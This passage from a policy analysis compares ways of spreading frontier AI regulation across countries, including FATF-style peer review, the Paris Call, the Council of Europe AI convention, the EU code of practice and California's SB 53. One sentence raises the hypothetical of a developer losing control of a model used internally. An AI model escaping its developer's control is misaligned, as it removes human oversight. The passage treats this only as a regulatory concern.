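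Exemptions for individual companies would also reduce the pressure. The letter of 26 June restored access for named partners, and a country that hosts developers would find it hard to refuse similar treatment to a large foreign bank or hospital group. Such organisations have the most influence over their own governments, and once they had access they would have little reason to lobby for a new law. Similarly, companies that can afford standard contractual clauses have little need for an adequacy decision.

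Finally, cutting off access could turn governments against American models. A country that has lost a model overnight may decide to pay for its own or rely on models that anyone can download and run. Developers would lose sales in every country that failed the test, so they would probably oppose the policy. The EU risks less when it withholds adequacy, because companies can still transfer data under contracts while the two governments negotiate.

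### Peer review without a penalty

FATF combined written recommendations, graded assessments and a public list that banks treated as a warning. International cooperation on frontier AI has begun to supply the expertise for a similar system, but almost none of these other elements.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in November 2024, with ten members including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya. The institutes test models together to find out why their results differ. This is useful because regulators can hardly rely on one another's evaluations until they measure the same thing in the same way. But the network examines models and testing methods, not its members' laws. It moved further from regulation in late 2025, when it dropped "safety" from its name and became a network for AI measurement, evaluation and science. CSIS notes that the British and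 American institutes had already dropped the word from their own names.

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to accept outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so an assessor would have little to grade. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

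Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Of the three, only this one might lead to anyone reviewing governments.

| Body or proposal | What it could grade governments against | Does it assess countries? | Who penalizes a poor result? |
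|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | 40 recommendations | Yes | Banks, to a disputed extent |
| Basel Committee | Detailed capital standards | Yes, its members | Nobody |
| Network of AI institutes | Nothing yet | No | Nobody |
| Paris Call | General promises | No | Nobody |
| UN proposal | A framework still to be written | Possibly | Still to be decided |

A standard would be the easiest part of peer review to supply, because the nine frameworks that CSIS compared already share a core set of duties. Reviewers could first check whether each government imposes those duties and, as FATF does, whether it enforces them.

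Finding companies to do what the banks do would be much harder. Cloud companies and AI developers might use a list of badly regulated countries as banks use the grey list, but only if they faced fines when foreign customers misused their services. The American chip rules put some similar pressure on data centres, but they govern who gets access to computing power, not how a country regulates developers.

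Every country has banks, so FATF can find something to correct almost anywhere. A review of frontier AI rules would matter mainly for the United States, China and the few other countries where companies train such models, and these governments are the best able to ignore a bad grade. FATF's pressure has worked mostly on countries that need foreign banks more than foreign banks need them. A frontier AI list would have to influence countries that depend less on others than others depend on them.

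The Basel Committee's reviews are therefore a better guide to what peer review could achieve. They carry no penalty, and they have led members to correct small differences from the standard but not deliberate ones. A review of frontier AI laws might similarly persuade New York and the EU to use the same incident form or the same definition of a serious breach. It probably would not persuade a government to introduce an audit it had already rejected.

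A small group of countries could begin peer reviews without waiting for the whole UN. FATF began with a limited membership, and regional bodies later extended its reviews to most of the world. A group without the United States or China could develop the method and show that reviews are possible, though it would leave out most of the leading developers.

### The European texts as models

The Council of Europe, which wrote Convention 108 on data protection, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on the subject, and countries outside Europe can join. The United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Signatories must also ratify the convention before they are bound by it.

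The convention requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have independent oversight, remedies for people whose rights AI has violated, and ways to assess risks. For companies that are not acting on behalf of the state, a party may apply the convention's provisions or address the risks through "other appropriate measures".

This flexibility made the convention easier to sign, but it leaves legislatures with most of the drafting. The convention doesn't define a frontier model, require developers to publish a safety framework or set a deadline for reporting incidents. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it largely exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. Some of the most serious risks from frontier models could arise before release, for example if a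 developer lost control of a model it was using internally. California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to address internal use in their frameworks.

The EU's code of practice has the opposite problem. It is detailed enough for a company to follow but was not written for a legislature to enact. CSIS notes, for instance, that the code requires outside evaluation of a model unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find a suitable evaluator. A government could adopt such rules almost unchanged, but it would still need a statute to define the companies covered, create penalties and name a regulator, because the code relies on the AI Act for all three.

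A government could refer to the code instead of copying it. California did this when it banned electronic devices that the EU directive on hazardous substances would ban. A short law could similarly require developers to follow the EU code or show that they had done something equally safe. This would spare a small country most of the drafting and give developers nothing new to learn. But the country would have to choose between applying later European changes automatically, which would let officials it did not elect change part of its law, and keeping a version that might soon be out of date.

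SB 53 may be the most practical model at present because it is a single short statute and two other legislatures have shown which parts they could change while keeping it workable. A foreign government could name its own agency, choose a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations and set its own penalties. Anthropic has also offered its transparency proposal as a text for legislators. CSIS quotes the company as saying the proposal could apply "at the federal, state, or international level", but Anthropic is one of the companies it would regulate.

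No intergovernmental body appears to have produced a model frontier AI law that leaves blanks for these choices and explains them, as UNCITRAL does for commercial law. Such a text would most help governments that have decided to act but have few lawyers. The bill still pending in Massachusetts shows that a ready text is not enough. A foreign government with no frontier AI developer has less reason than Massachusetts to make the subject a priority.

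### Could the form spread without the values?

Some legal scholars object to using the AI Act as a template at all. In early 2024, shortly before the EU adopted it, they argued that other countries might copy its form and end up with weaker protection for the rights it was supposed to defend.

The argument starts from the EU's lack of a general power to pass laws protecting fundamental rights. Because of this, the EU based most of the AI Act on its power to regulate the single market and borrowed the methods of product safety law. Those methods treat a risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works better for a machine that might injure its operator than for discrimination or surveillance, where many small intrusions can add up to a serious loss of freedom even if none is severe on its own. The Act also leaves companies and private standards bodies to decide what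 its broad requirements mean in practice, and few citizens have any say in those decisions.

Most other legislatures face no such limit and could protect rights directly. The scholars fear that these legislatures will copy the EU anyway, especially if they lack technical staff, and that everyone will then treat a certificate of conformity as proof that a system respects people's rights. The scholars also worried that the EU was pressing the Council of Europe to make its convention more like the AI Act, which would have weakened the main alternative.

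There are good replies to this. The final convention kept its emphasis on human rights and did not become a product safety law. Governments also seldom copy a European law whole. Brazil's general AI bill, for example, combines risk categories like the EU's with rights for people affected by AI systems. In many countries, the realistic alternative to a flawed copy is no AI law at all, though a flawed law can make it harder to pass a better one later. Few countries have copied the Act in any form, so the feared outcome has had little chance to occur so far.

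The objection is also weaker for frontier models than for the systems the scholars mainly had in mind. Helping someone make a biological weapon resembles an ordinary safety hazard much more than discrimination in hiring does, even if nobody can estimate its likelihood very precisely. For these models, the American template may be more likely to crowd out other concerns. A country that copied the states' definition of catastrophic risk would leave out large-scale manipulation, which the EU code covers, and its legislators might then consider the subject of frontier AI closed.
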